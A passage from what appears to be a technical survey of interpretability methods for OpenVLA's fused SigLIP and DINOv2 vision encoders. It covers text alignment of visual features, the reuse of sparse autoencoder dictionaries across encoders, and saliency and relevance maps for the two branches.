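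To test this, Balasubramanian and colleagues used DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photos. They used its classifier to produce ten reference descriptions for each component. With one shared map, 8% of the descriptions matched exactly. Using separate maps raised this to 15.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 18.5%. The ranking supports CompAlign, but even the best match rate is low, so a single label for a component deserves little trust.

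DINOv2 has no such classifier to supply reference labels, so the evidence for it comes from Waterbirds, where the researchers replaced the ten components most associated with location with their averages. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, but only from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2, which had little room to improve. These results show that text can be used to find components related to the background in DINO, but they are weaker evidence for DINOv2.

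The decomposition should suit OpenVLA's DINOv2 branch well. OpenVLA takes the patch tokens from this branch without a final normalisation, so each token is an exact sum of what the earlier layers added. The maps would need refitting because the published ones translate the encoder's final output.

### Training text onto DINOv2

A researcher can also bypass CLIP's image encoder and align text with DINOv2 directly. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, do this with a method called dino.txt. They freeze DINOv2, place two new transformer layers on top, and train these together with a new text encoder on images and captions. The image vector joins the class token to the average of the patch tokens:

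$$g = [\,c'\,;\ \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_p f'_p\,]$$

The primes mark the output of the two new layers. Because the average is part of $g$, the training signal reaches every patch. To find an object, one compares each $f'_p$ with the half of the text vector that corresponds to the average. According to *dinov3.seg* (2026), the same alignment is available for DINOv3.

The text in dino.txt matches $f'_p$, the patch features from the two layers added to DINOv2, not DINOv2's own patch tokens. A dino.txt phrase vector therefore can't serve as a probe on OpenVLA's features unless those features first pass through DINOv2's last layer and the two added layers.

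Talk2DINO goes in the opposite direction, moving the text instead of the image features. Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, leave both CLIP and DINOv2 unchanged and train a small network that turns a CLIP text vector into a vector in DINOv2's patch space:

$$\psi(t) = W_b^\top \tanh(W_a^\top t + b_a) + b_b$$

During training, each attention head in DINOv2's last layer provides an average of the patch tokens, with more weight on the regions it attends to. The method takes the average that best matches the caption and trains $\psi$ to bring the two closer while separating mismatched pairs. The large version learns about 1.6 million weights from around 80,000 captioned images.

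Talk2DINO is the closest fit for OpenVLA because its large version uses the same DINOv2 variant, with 14-pixel patches and registers. The vector $\psi(t)$ has 1024 entries and can be compared with each patch token, which also shows where in the frame the concept scores highly. However, $\psi$ is trained for last-layer tokens from DINOv2 with the public weights. Retraining it on the policy's branch would fix the mismatch in both layer and weights, and needs no robot labels.

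### Into CLIP's space and back

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use one map to translate a classifier's features into CLIP's space, erase a concept there, and use a second map to translate the result back to see whether the prediction changes. They use these tests to build two kinds of explanation: the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it.

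Comparing images with text in CLIP's space also requires a correction for the modality gap. Canizales and colleagues adopt the one from SpLiCE, which subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average concept vector from every text vector, then rescales the results to length 1. Before the rescaling, the score becomes

$$(v-\mu_{\text{img}})\cdot(t-\mu_{\text{txt}}) = v\cdot t - v\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}} - \mu_{\text{img}}\cdot t + \mu_{\text{img}}\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}}$$

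The second term removes the advantage of images that resemble text in general, and the third removes the advantage of phrases that fit almost any image. SpLiCE takes $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from MSCOCO, a set of everyday photos, while Canizales and colleagues use the dataset under study. The dataset under study is probably better for a robot with a fixed camera. The average frame contains the table and the arm, so subtracting it leaves what is particular to the current frame. If the features are mapped from DINOv2 by a learned map, $\mu_{\text{img}}$ should be the average of the mapped features.

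Mapping from CLIP back to the classifier needs care. Researchers can either invert the first map mathematically or learn a new one. Canizales and colleagues compared these options using labelled probes that output about 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it isn't. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space, the inverted map raised the probe's output from 0.93 to 10.6, a meaningless value for such a probe. The learned map lowered it from 0.92 to 0.79, a small change in the right direction.

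They also checked what the round trip does on its own, without any erasure:

| Classifier and concept | Original | After the round trip | After erasing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, wings | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| ResNet18, horns | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19, wings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| VGG19, horns | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Mapping VGG19's features into CLIP's space and back damaged "horns" more than the erasure did. Canizales and colleagues attribute this to compressing 4096 features into CLIP's 512. OpenVLA's DINOv2 branch would lose less, but going from 1024 dimensions to 512 still discards at least half of them.

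There is a way to avoid most of this loss in a policy. Let $e$ be the mapped features, $e'$ the same features after the erasure, and $B$ the matrix of the learned map back. Instead of replacing DINOv2's vector $d$ with the translated one, a researcher can add only the change:

$$d' = d + B(e'-e)$$

Everything that CLIP's space can't hold then stays in $d'$.

### What a map into CLIP may miss

Developers added DINOv2 to policies for detail that contrastive encoders tend to lose, and mapping its features into CLIP's space may discard that detail. Suppose one DINOv2 entry indicates that a cup is present and another that the gripper is touching it, while CLIP's vector depends only on the first. The regression then gives the contact entry a weight of zero. As a result, the phrase "a gripper holding a cup" scores the same with and without contact, although a probe trained on labelled DINOv2 features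 could distinguish the two cases.

The limit isn't absolute, since most mapped encoders beat CLIP itself in Moayeri and colleagues' colour test. A map can therefore carry a property more precisely than CLIP's own image vectors do, though CLIP probably needs at least a rough direction for the property so that the regression has something to fit. Talk2DINO and dino.txt learn from captions instead of copying CLIP's image vectors, but captions rarely mention details such as whether a gripper touches a cup.

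Image pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't offer a direct test. *Eyes Wide Shut?* built its MMVP benchmark from pairs like this. A version for robot policies, which is a proposal here, could work as follows:

1. Render pairs of frames that differ in one detail, such as a cup between the fingers or just behind them.
2. Keep the pairs with a high similarity in CLIP and a low one in the policy's DINOv2 branch. Frames from one camera all look alike, so it is better to rank the pairs than to reuse MMVP's fixed thresholds.
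3. Fit the map on other images.
4. For each pair, check whether the phrase gives the higher score to the frame it describes.
5. On the same pairs, test a labelled probe on DINOv2's features and another on the mapped features, each trained on different scenes.

Guessing gets half of the pairs right, and with 100 pairs, a score of up to about 60% could be luck. CLIP itself will do badly because of how the pairs were chosen, so the useful comparison is between the phrase and the two labelled probes.

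| Probe on DINOv2 | Probe on mapped features | Phrase | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The text-based probe is usable for this concept |
| Works | Works | Fails | The map keeps the detail, but the phrase's vector points elsewhere |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The map has discarded the detail |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | DINOv2 separates the pairs by something else, or the concept isn't linearly readable |

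In the second case, other wordings are worth trying. In the third, no wording will help, so the researcher has to go back to labelled frames or train a different alignment.

A cheaper measure needs no labels or phrases. For a pair with DINOv2 vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, one calculates how much of their difference survives the map:

$$r = \frac{\lVert W(d_1-d_2)\rVert}{\lVert d_1-d_2\rVert}$$

If $r$ is much smaller for the contact pairs than for random pairs of frames, the map suppresses contact more than ordinary differences between frames. A low $r$ is a reason to doubt text probes for contact, though even with a high $r$ there is no guarantee that any phrase gives the right direction.

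## Reusing sparse autoencoder dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate concepts without labels or phrases, but people still have to name the entries in its dictionary, and there can be tens of thousands. Someone who already has a labelled SigLIP dictionary therefore has good reason to try it on OpenVLA before training a new one.

### What ties a dictionary to one encoder, layer and scale

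An SAE turns a feature vector $x$ into a list of strengths $f$, and then turns the strengths back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(E(x-b_0)\big), \qquad \hat x = b_0 + \sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Each row of the matrix $E$ detects one dictionary entry, and $d_k$ is the direction that entry adds to the reconstruction. TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $E$, $b_0$ and the directions to reduce the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ over millions of vectors. Some SAEs replace TopK with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and add a penalty on large strengths.

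Like a probe's weights, the rows of $E$ and the directions fit only the coordinates of the features the SAE was trained on. Applying a SigLIP dictionary to OpenVLA's shorter DINOv2 vectors causes an error, but applying it to the wrong SigLIP layer doesn't, because SigLIP's layers all have the same width.

The policy's features should also match the scale of those the SAE was trained on. Suppose an entry in a ReLU SAE fires when its row's product with the features exceeds 2, and a patch showing a held cup gives 3. If the policy's features are half as large, perhaps because the SAE was trained on features taken after the encoder's final normalisation and the policy takes them before it, the product is 1.5 and the entry stays at zero. Such a mismatch can go unnoticed with a TopK SAE, because it selects $K$ entries for any input, even noise.

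A quick test is to compare the fraction of variance unexplained on the public encoder and on the policy's branch:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}x\rVert^2}$$

If it rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, the dictionary is probably still usable, though its labels need to be checked on robot frames. If it rises to 0.60, the SAE needs more training on the policy's features or retraining from scratch. Continuing from the old SAE may preserve some labels, but each entry that matters should be inspected again.

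The FVU can be misleading when a few patch tokens have very large norms. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on several encoders. The FVU was much lower for the large SigLIP 2 model (0.042) than for the large DINOv2 model (0.115), but the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed tokens was almost the same (0.925 and 0.917). At a cosine of 0.925, at least 14% of a token's squared length is missing from the reconstruction. SigLIP 2's FVU is probably lower because tokens with very large norms dominate the total variance, and the SAE reconstructs those tokens almost perfectly (FVU 0.001). It is therefore worth calculating the FVU again without them.

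### Three kinds of dictionary for a fused encoder

If an old dictionary doesn't fit, or covers only one branch, a researcher can train new ones in three ways:

| Dictionary | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One for each branch | Finding what each encoder represents | Shared concepts have to be matched afterwards |
| One for the joined vector | Finding combinations across branches | The branch with more variance can dominate |
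| One shared code with a decoder for each encoder | Comparing the same entry across encoders | May reconstruct each encoder less well than its own SAE |

The simplest choice is to train a separate dictionary for each encoder. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this for the large versions of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. Its patch SAEs use activations from the second-to-last layer, as OpenVLA does. Each SAE has 16,384 entries, of which about 32 are active per patch. Training on ImageNet used 100 million patch tokens, equivalent to about 390,000 images of 256 patches each. The tokens were shuffled first to reduce correlations caused by location. Shuffling is especially important with a fixed robot camera, because the same patches show the table in nearly every frame.

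A short literature search found no SAE trained on OpenVLA's own SigLIP or DINOv2 branch, though other work applies SAEs to robot policies. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses SAE features to explain why a policy failed. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a policy's features may not separate cleanly into concepts, because a robot can complete a task without a general understanding of it.

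With separate dictionaries, an entry's contribution to the projector's first layer can be computed exactly. A SigLIP entry with strength $f_k$ and direction $d_k$ adds $f_k W_S d_k$ to the layer's output, where $W_S$ contains the columns of the layer's weight matrix that multiply SigLIP's features. The part of the features that the SAE failed to reconstruct also passes through $W_S$, so the active entries never account for the whole input.

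One can find concepts that both branches share by comparing the patches where their entries fire. If a SigLIP entry fires on 1,000 patches, a DINOv2 entry on 800, and both on 600, their Jaccard similarity is 600 divided by the 1,200 patches where at least one fires, or 0.5. The similarity would probably be low for a SigLIP entry for cups and a DINOv2 entry for fingers touching something, even though representing a held cup requires both.

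### The scale problem in a joint dictionary

An SAE trained on the joined vector could have a single entry for cup and contact together. However, its training error is a sum over all 2176 numbers, so the branch with more variance has more influence on what the SAE learns.

Suppose each of DINOv2's 1024 numbers has a variance of 1 and each of SigLIP's 1152 has a variance of 25. The total variance is then

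$$1024\times 1 + 1152\times 25 = 29{,}824$$

DINOv2 accounts for 1,024 of the total variance, or 3.4%. A joint SAE can therefore explain 96.6% of the variance while reconstructing only the average of DINOv2's features. An SAE that explains 90% overall might explain 93% of SigLIP's variance and none of DINOv2's.

The limit on active entries makes this worse. An entry that explains 1% of SigLIP's variance lowers the error by 288, while one that explains 1% of DINOv2's variance lowers it by about 10. Training will favour the SigLIP entry even if both are equally useful to the policy.

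The remedy is to normalise each branch before joining them:

$$\tilde x = \left[\frac{d-\mu_D}{\sigma_D\sqrt{1024}}\,;\ \frac{s-\mu_S}{\sigma_S\sqrt{1152}}\right]$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_S$ are the branches' average vectors, and $\sigma_D^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are their average variances per number. This scaling gives each branch a total variance of 1. Without the square roots, SigLIP would have 53% of the total variance because its vectors contain more numbers. Using one scale per branch, rather than one per number, preserves the relative sizes of the numbers within each branch. Using a dictionary entry's direction in the policy requires multiplying each half by its branch's original scale.

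Even when two encoders' features have equal variance, an SAE may reconstruct one encoder's features less accurately because they are harder to express with a few directions. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) should therefore be calculated separately for each branch and compared with the FVU of an SAE trained on that branch alone.

It is also worth checking how many entries draw on each branch. For entry $k$, let $d_k^D$ and $d_k^S$ be the DINOv2 and SigLIP halves of its direction in the normalised space. DINOv2's share is

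$$a_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^D\rVert^2}{\lVert d_k^D\rVert^2+\lVert d_k^S\rVert^2}$$

If nearly all shares are close to 0 or 1, the joint SAE has learned two separate dictionaries. Similar "split" dictionaries can occur with image and text vectors. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) addresses them by adding a loss that encourages paired inputs to use the same entries and by randomly masking one input during training. This method could be tried on paired SigLIP and DINOv2 patches, but its theoretical argument for shared entries depends on an aligned space, which these two encoders don't have.

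An entry with a share near 0.5 may still need only one branch to fire. For example, the SAE might detect a cup from SigLIP alone and add DINOv2's typical cup features to the reconstruction. To test this, one can replace DINOv2's half of the input with its average and count how many of the entry's activations remain.

An SAE trained on robot data can also merge concepts that nearly always occur together in that data. If the gripper closes only around cups in the training frames, a "held cup" entry may respond just as strongly to a held bowl.

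### Universal Sparse Autoencoders

The third option gives all encoders the same numbered list of concepts. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such an SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer (ViT) that had learned to classify ImageNet photos. Each image encoder $i$ has its own SAE encoder and its own set of directions, but entry 500 is meant to stand for the same concept in all three:

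$$f = \text{TopK}\big(E^{(i)}(x^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat x^{(j)} = \sum_k f_k\,d_k^{(j)}$$

Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the three image encoders at random.
2. Turn a batch of its features into strengths $f$.
3. Use these strengths to reconstruct the features of all three encoders for the same images.
4. Add up the three reconstruction errors.
5. Update the SAE encoder and directions of the model picked in step 1.

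The total error falls only if the strengths computed from SigLIP also help reconstruct the activations of DINOv2 and the ViT. Updating one model at a time saves memory and computation. Training took about three days on a single graphics card.

The SAE had 6,144 entries and took final-layer patch tokens from encoders with vectors of at most 768 dimensions. Thasarathan and colleagues standardised each model's features to remove differences in scale. They also resampled DINOv2's tokens to match the 16-pixel patches of the other two encoders. OpenVLA would not need this resampling, since both branches use the same grid.

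The shared code was somewhat less accurate than separate SAEs. It explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's features, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the ViT's, while separate SAEs explained about 80%, 70% and 70%. On a set of face photos, the shared code explained 52% of the variance in SigLIP's features. There are no results for robot frames.

To see which entries are shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each one fired for each encoder. If $p_i$ is the share of an entry's activations that comes from encoder $i$, its firing entropy is

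$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

An entry that fires for only one encoder has an entropy of 0, one that fires equally often for two has 0.63, and one that fires equally often for all three has 1. On ImageNet, the values formed two main groups. More than 1,000 entries were at the peak near 1, and another group was near 0.6, which suggests entries that fire mostly for two encoders. Very few were below 0.2. On the face photos and a set of textures, the paper describes three groups, corresponding to one, two and three encoders.

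Entropy measures only how evenly an entry's activations are spread across the encoders. An entry could fire on 1,000 patches for each encoder, never on the same ones, and still have an entropy of 1. The paper therefore also measures the proportion of an entry's activations in one encoder that coincide with activations in both others. Among the 1,000 most important entries, this proportion was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. For roughly the first 100, it was between 0.5 and 0.8. The encoders seem to share a core of important concepts and overlap much less beyond it.

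The entries that fired only for DINOv2 included ones for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. Some SigLIP entries responded both to an object and to its written name, such as a star shape and the word "star". These examples fit the usual division between spatial detail and meaning, but they come from the small group of entries specific to one encoder, so they don't show how much of each encoder's information is spatial or semantic.

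Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, propose a stricter way to share entries. Their method adds up each entry's scores across all encoders and allows only the $K$ entries with the highest totals to fire in any encoder. They trained it on DINO features and on CLIP's image and text features, normalising the error for each, which also addresses the scale problem. In their tests, the concepts that an entry stood for in different encoders had a Jaccard similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a Universal SAE.

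Also, 9% of the Universal SAE's entries never fired for DINO, 31% never fired for CLIP images and 39% never fired for CLIP text. But Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues included text, which the original Universal SAE did not.

*SPARC* is less suitable for identifying which branch carries a concept, because it selects entries by their total score across encoders. Suppose the cup entry scores 0.2 in DINOv2 and 5 in SigLIP. The high total can activate the entry in both, even though 0.2 might not have been enough by itself. A Universal SAE selects active entries separately from each encoder's features.

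### What this means for carrying a SigLIP dictionary to DINOv2

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each encoder and compared that SAE's directions with those the Universal SAE had learned for the same encoder. They paired the directions one to one to make the matches as close as possible.

| Encoder | Mean cosine, top 1,000 shared entries | Matches above 0.5, all entries |
|---|---|---|
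| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 26% |
| Supervised ViT | 0.52 | 38% |
| SigLIP | 0.40 | 23% |

The figures of 0.65, 0.52 and 0.40 measure how much of a single-encoder dictionary is retained when the same encoder shares a code with others. They cover only the 1,000 entries that most often fired in all three encoders together. None compares SigLIP with DINOv2, so they don't show how much of a SigLIP dictionary would carry over to DINOv2.

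Little of the SigLIP dictionary carries over to the shared code, where 77% of its entries have no match with a cosine of at least 0.5. Even 0.5 is a loose match, since one direction then accounts for only a quarter of the other's squared length. Anyone who trains a shared code for OpenVLA will probably have to label most of it again. Some of the mismatch may come from SAE training itself, since two SAEs trained on the same encoder with different random seeds can also differ. The paper compares its results with random directions, which never matched above 0.5, but a second SAE trained on the same encoder would be a more informative baseline.

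The Universal SAE has to learn a separate direction in each encoder, even for a concept that both represent, so a SigLIP direction can't be used in DINOv2.

The labels can still be useful. A researcher can run robot frames through both branches, record the patches where the SigLIP dictionary entry labelled "cup" fires, and train a linear probe on DINOv2's tokens to predict those patches. If the probe works on new scenes, DINOv2's tokens contain linearly readable information about whatever makes the SigLIP entry fire. The probe also learns the entry's mistakes, so the researcher needs a few hand-labelled frames to check that it detects cups.

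### Do dictionary entries match human concepts?

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that people can understand the entries. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT. The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores were only between 0.02 and 0.43.

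The score is the correlation between an entry's actual activations and those a language model predicts from its explanation of the entry. First, a vision-language model describes each square of a 4 by 4 grid over each image. The language model uses the descriptions and activations for five images where the entry is highly active to suggest what the entry stands for. It then uses this explanation to predict activations for five more such images and five random ones.

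A low score may also come from poor descriptions, because each square covers 56 by 56 pixels and the prompt asks only for textures, shapes and colours. In a small user study, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a wide 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

Many of these SAEs were also not very sparse. By the paper's measure, about half of all entries were active in one type of SAE and a fifth in another, compared with under 1% in the third. Their interpretability scores, averaged over encoders and datasets, were 0.26, 0.08 and 0.35 respectively. The results are still a reason not to judge an SAE by its reconstruction, but they may understate what a well-tuned sparse dictionary can do. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that most of the usual quality measures didn't correlate strongly with each other, so a good value on one is weak evidence of an SAE's quality.

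Annotated concepts provide a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) study SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. For each annotated concept, such as a striped belly on a bird, they look for entries that fire on the images showing it. Because an SAE often splits one concept among several entries, they build a small group for each concept. They start with the best-matching entry, keep adding the one that best covers the images still missing, and stop when another entry no longer helps.

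The size of the dictionary affects this score, since with more entries there are more chances of a good match. So Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also test each group on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. With $z_i$ equal to 1 if entry $i$ fires and 0 if it doesn't, the response to adding the attribute is

$$\delta = \max_{i\in I} z_i^{\text{with}} - \max_{i\in I} z_i^{\text{without}}$$

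where $I$ is the group of entries matched to it. A value of 1 means that the group switches on as it should. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less correctly to these changes, so the paper recommends a moderate size. In its checks, these two measures were the only ones that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

For the held cup, simulated frames with and without contact could serve as the image pairs, but the method's rule for detecting a concept would need to change. The method counts a concept as present when any entry in the group fires. This works if one entry responds to cups held from above and another to cups held from the side, but not if the dictionary has one entry for cups and one for contact, because a held cup is then present only when both fire. A small classifier on the entries' strengths could test for such combinations.

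### Where an entry fires and what makes it fire

People usually name an entry by looking at the patches where it activates most strongly, but this can go wrong for entries that depend on the whole image. Ro and colleagues tested for this by taking two crops of the same photo, shifted by one patch. Most patches contain the same pixels in both crops, but their position and surroundings differ slightly. If an entry responds to local content, its activations should stay on the same part of the scene, while those of a global entry may move elsewhere. They measured how far each entry's activations moved and averaged over five images.

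In CLIP's large model, 4,881 of 32,768 entries (15%) were global by this measure. With larger input images, the share was 32%. Global entries were most active on patch tokens with unusually large norms, which often occur in plain background areas.

Ro and colleagues then removed each group of entries from the features and trained linear probes to segment images. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent:

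| Encoder | All features | Global entries removed | Local entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| DINOv2, base | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

The pattern was much the same in all three encoders, so local information isn't unique to DINOv2. The comparison is somewhat uneven because CLIP's local group is almost six times as large as its global one. Removing the same number of randomly chosen entries would show how much of the drop comes from the number removed.

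This test is useful before matching dictionary entries between OpenVLA's branches by the patches where they fire. A global SigLIP entry for cups might fire on the table, far from the DINOv2 entry for the cup's rim, and the two entries would then appear unrelated.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for the image patches that cause a dictionary entry to fire. In one photo, an entry they named "despair" was strongest on a patch of background floor, but they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. To check such results, they inserted patches into a blank image in order of estimated importance. The entries recovered their activation faster than when the patches with the highest activations were inserted first.

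They also inspected 100 entries per layer by hand. Entries that fired in a different part of the image from their cause were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22 of CLIP's large model. OpenVLA takes features from near the end of both encoders, where this problem may be common. These tests cover what in the image activates an entry. Testing whether the entry affects the robot's action requires a separate intervention in the policy.

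### Using a language model's dictionary on visual tokens

Language models already have large dictionaries with written labels, which could save the work of naming visual entries. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, use them on the visual tokens of a vision-language model. Their method, VISTA, keeps the vision encoder and the language model frozen and trains a linear projector between them. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

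$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\rVert^2$$

Here $e^l$ stands for the visual tokens at language-model layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies. The extra term pushes the projector towards producing tokens that a text-trained SAE can reconstruct. On average, adding this term more than tripled how often the strongest text labels described something visible in the image.

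The extra training matters more for some language models than for others. Without it, visual tokens fit the text dictionary only in the late layers of Gemma models and in no layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is a reason for caution about reusing a text dictionary in OpenVLA, although OpenVLA uses Llama 2 rather than Llama 3.1.

Whether a label appeared in the right place depended heavily on the vision encoder. With the smallest Gemma model, the strongest token for an object lay inside that object's box in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (another self-supervised encoder) and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's result may be close to chance, since a randomly chosen patch would do about as well if the box covered a fifth of the image. CLIP's score improved with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's. The main experiments didn't include SigLIP.

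Kravets and colleagues then changed the tokens on an object by subtracting that object's text direction or adding another object's. A language model judged the resulting descriptions of 100 images. In the table, "partial" means the change worked but the description also included invented details.

| Encoder | Removal: full, partial, failed | Replacement: full, partial, failed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 47, 49, 4 | 59, 28, 13 |
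| I-JEPA | 8, 25, 67 | 17, 47, 36 |
| CLIP | 18, 4, 78 | 7, 4, 89 |
| DINOv2, projector trained without the SAE term | 10, 2, 88 | 3, 0, 97 |

The last row shows that DINOv2's good localization isn't enough without the retrained projector. Retraining OpenVLA's projector would change the policy, so the dictionary would describe the new policy and not necessarily the original. Each of OpenVLA's projected tokens also combines information from both encoders. If a feature labeled "cup" activated on one of these tokens, a researcher would have to mask SigLIP and DINOv2 in turn to find out where the information came from.

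## Reusing saliency maps

Most saliency methods have no fitted weights, so a researcher can rerun them on OpenVLA instead of reusing an old result. Interpreting the new map is harder, because two encoders process every patch and the robot's actions may depend on a patch through only one of them, or through both in opposite ways.

### What each kind of map needs

An attention map shows how strongly one vector in the network draws on each patch. For SigLIP, the obvious vector to use is the learned query in its pooling step, but OpenVLA never runs that step. A researcher can still run it on a robot frame, but the map then shows which patches SigLIP would use to summarize the image, not which ones the robot policy used. DINOv2 has no pooling query. Its class token also attends to the patches, but OpenVLA discards that token.

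OpenVLA's action tokens attend to its visual tokens. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses a method called attention rollout to turn this kind of attention into a 16 by 16 map for another policy. For each layer, it averages the attention over the heads, adds an identity matrix to account for the information a token keeps from the layer before, and rescales the rows. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers. In OpenVLA, the result would be a single map for both encoders, because each visual token already combines features from both.

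Gradient and relevance maps trace a number the model outputs back to the input. They require access to the weights and a suitable number to explain. For CLIP, this is usually the similarity score between an image and a sentence, which OpenVLA doesn't compute. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) solves the same problem for navigation policies by holding the generated action sequence fixed and explaining the model's score for that sequence.

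For OpenVLA, the equivalent is the log-probability of the chosen action tokens. This has a drawback for movements, because neighbouring bins compete. If a patch shifts probability from one bin to the next, it counts as evidence against the chosen action even though the movement hardly changes. A better number for one dimension of the movement is its expected value,

$$y = \sum_{b=1}^{256} p_b\,v_b$$

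where $p_b$ is the probability of bin $b$ and $v_b$ the movement it stands for.

Occlusion maps don't require access to the encoder's internals. The researcher hides part of the image, runs the policy again and measures how much the action changes. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) does this without access to the policy's weights. Its method perturbs regions that are irrelevant to the task and edits out those that affect the action too much. Because OpenVLA receives two copies of each frame, a researcher can also hide a region from one encoder and leave it visible to the other.

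### SigLIP and DINOv2 side by side

In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) show maps from SigLIP, DINOv2 and their own encoder, CAIP, for the same frames from first-person videos of people working with their hands. SigLIP's attention scatters over a few patches, often in plain background. DINOv2's map divides the scene cleanly into objects but doesn't single out the ones relevant to the instruction. CAIP's map highlights the hands and the object they are handling.

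The researchers have a reason to make CAIP look good, and they made the three pictures in different ways. For SigLIP, they averaged the pooling query's attention over its heads. For CAIP, they took the maximum over heads and words, removed the lower half of the values and increased the contrast of the rest. The same treatment might have made SigLIP's map look tidier too.

The picture of DINOv2's features comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the patch features vary most. Sharma and colleagues displayed the first three directions as red, green and blue, so patches with similar features have similar colours. The picture shows how the features group, but it isn't a saliency map, and a clearly outlined cup may have no effect on the action.

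None of the three maps shows what a robot used. In the robot experiments, the policies read each encoder's patch tokens, so they did not use the pooling query behind SigLIP's map. Policies using SigLIP and DINOv2 averaged 42.4% and 42.0% success over six real-world tasks, even though the two encoders' maps are very different. Policies using CAIP averaged 76.0%. Even CAIP's attention, which takes the instruction as input, gives nearly the same map for every word in it.

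### Artefact patches and registers

Sharma and colleagues link SigLIP's bright background patches to artefact patches, which are tokens with unusually large norms that often occur in plain areas of an image. The usual explanation is that the network has little local detail to preserve in those areas, so it uses these tokens to store information about the whole image. Register tokens give the network a separate place for that information. OpenVLA's DINOv2 branch has four register tokens and its SigLIP branch has none, so artefact patches are more likely in the SigLIP branch.

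The summary tokens that Heinrich and colleagues found in SigLIP 2 are a related problem, but they stay at the same positions in every image. The researchers classified ImageNet photos from one token at a time by comparing it with its 20 nearest neighbours. Tokens at positions 13, 176 and 242 stood out for their accuracy. If the numbers run row by row over a 16 by 16 grid, all three positions lie on the edge of the image. DINOv3 had no such positions.

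OpenVLA uses the original SigLIP, which may not have fixed summary tokens either. To check, a researcher can classify varied photos using the token at each position of the policy's SigLIP branch and record the average norm at that position. Robot frames are a poor choice for this test because a fixed camera always shows the same wall in the same place, so an ordinary artefact patch would look like a fixed summary token.

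Suppose a saliency map highlights a patch of wall in the top row. The researcher can hide the wall in the image, then restore it and replace only that patch's token with its average. If hiding the wall doesn't change the action but replacing the token changes it a lot, the token holds information from elsewhere in the scene. For example, the robot may be using information about a cup that is stored in the wall patch's token.

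Registers cause a different problem when a researcher traces relevance through DINOv2 back to the pixels, because some of the relevance passes through register tokens, which have no position in the image. *Look Where It Matters* leaves its policy's own register tokens out of the map for this reason. The omitted share is worth reporting, because the map would otherwise seem to account for all of the relevance.

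### Two maps for one action

A fused policy needs one map for each branch. No published work seems to have made such a pair for a robot policy, but channel concatenation makes it straightforward:

1. Run the policy on a frame and choose the number $y$ to explain.
2. Record the input of the projector's first layer, which has 2176 values for each of the 256 patches.
3. Trace $y$ back to these values. This gives a signed relevance $r_{p,c}$ for each patch $p$ and channel $c$.
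4. Add up the relevance for each branch:

$$R^D_p = \sum_{c=1}^{1024} r_{p,c}, \qquad R^S_p = \sum_{c=1025}^{2176} r_{p,c}$$

5. Arrange both results on the 16 by 16 grid and draw them with the same colour scale, next to their totals.

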